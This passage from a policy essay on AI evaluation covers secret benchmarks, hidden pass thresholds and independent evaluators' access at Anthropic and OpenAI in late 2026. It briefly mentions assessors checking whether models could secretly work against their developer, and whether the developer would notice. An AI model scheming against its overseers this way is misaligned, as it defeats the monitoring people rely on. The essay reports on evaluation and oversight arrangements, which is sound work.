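New questions can be expensive. Chris Canal, the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Such a flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid for it against the Russian and North Korean governments.

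Secret questions may also measure the wrong thing. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and, eventually, 13 benchmarks. Each benchmark weighted abilities such as coding, safety and communication. The developers couldn't see the weights, but they could learn about them by comparing their expected and actual scores. Switching from public to private versions narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private version rewarded.

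This simulation has many hand-picked settings, and Dave and colleagues offer it as a source of hypotheses. It also concerns customer satisfaction rather than safety. But its learning mechanism is realistic, because developers that get a score after every attempt can work out what a secret test rewards. Blum and Hardt's remedy for machine learning competitions was to update a team's displayed score only when a new entry beat the team's previous best by a clear margin, which gives the team much less to learn from.

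A regulator could also publish the questions' general subject but hide the threshold. Suppose it draws the threshold *c* at random from a 10-point range. Within that range, each extra point raises the chance of passing by 10 percentage points. If passing is worth 10, each extra point is worth 1 on average, so a developer will leave its score alone if gaining a point takes effort worth 2. To a developer that cares only about the average payoff, a hidden threshold is equivalent to obligations that grow gradually over the same range.

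A developer could work out the secret threshold after a few attempts. Ignoring sampling error, four pass-or-fail verdicts can narrow its location from a 10-point range to about 0.6 points. The regulator would have to limit the attempts or redraw the threshold.

Fairness is the more serious objection. A company can't plan for a rule it doesn't know, or easily appeal against one. An official could also pick the threshold after seeing the score, but depositing a sealed copy of it with a third party before the test would prevent that. Publishing it afterwards would let everyone check the verdict.

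### Letting someone else run the test

New York's exam scores stopped bunching once teachers no longer marked their own students' papers. An outside tester at a release gate would similarly take over from the developer the choice of prompt, the grading and the decision whether to rerun a test. The developer would still train the model and could train it on the test questions, so outside testing works best with questions the developer hasn't seen.

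Testers usually depend on the companies they test, because companies give access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. Some testers said they were getting days with a model instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap, and can't run large evaluations before release. At a capability trigger, these limits favour the developer, because a rushed tester is likely to get a low score from the model.

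Payment can create the same dependence. METR doesn't accept compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have provided it with access and free use of their models. Anthropic took a different approach in September 2026, announcing that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would evaluate its models. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. A business with that much invested in the partnership has an obvious reason to keep its partner happy. Funding evaluations through a levy on developers, with a regulator assigning the evaluators, would weaken that dependence.

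### What outside evaluators can see in late 2026

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it can't publish all the information relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would examine that information and publish their conclusions.

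Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's approval to publish.

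These terms followed a dispute. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that, according to its sources, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But it disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. A test for bunching could not have produced this finding, because it concerned one company's judgement about a handful of models.

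However, readers can't fully check this review, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines OpenAI's terms, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, with those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

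| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) run | Saved versions of the model, records of training and test runs, monitoring records | Covers one training run |
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Selected models, training data and test results | OpenAI must confirm facts learned from staff unless Apollo can establish them independently |
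| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected tests, many past transcripts, a few models | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models | Models and systems inside OpenAI | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Both can tell readers if the removals affected their conclusions. OpenAI can't request a redaction from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined.

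Critics compared this with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

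### Which checks this access would permit

METR's team at Anthropic could probably carry out all the checks on a single model. Using the same systems as the company's risk staff, it could test the model on new questions under its own settings. It could also reconstruct how many runs and variants came before a reported score, if Anthropic kept the records. Publishing that number might be harder, because Anthropic treats training information as commercially sensitive. Agreeing never to redact the number of runs would do the company little harm.

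At OpenAI, Transluce may use some of its own tests on the models it can access, so a small held-out retest is possible. But a release gate applies before release, when a ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most. A selection of past transcripts also can't show how many runs OpenAI made in total. METR might be able to count them from the records of test runs it can access, but only for one training run.

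Under the published terms, no developer deposits its test settings with an outsider beforehand, and no outsider is in charge of the official test. The closest plan is a second Transluce assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, in which OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its model release decisions.
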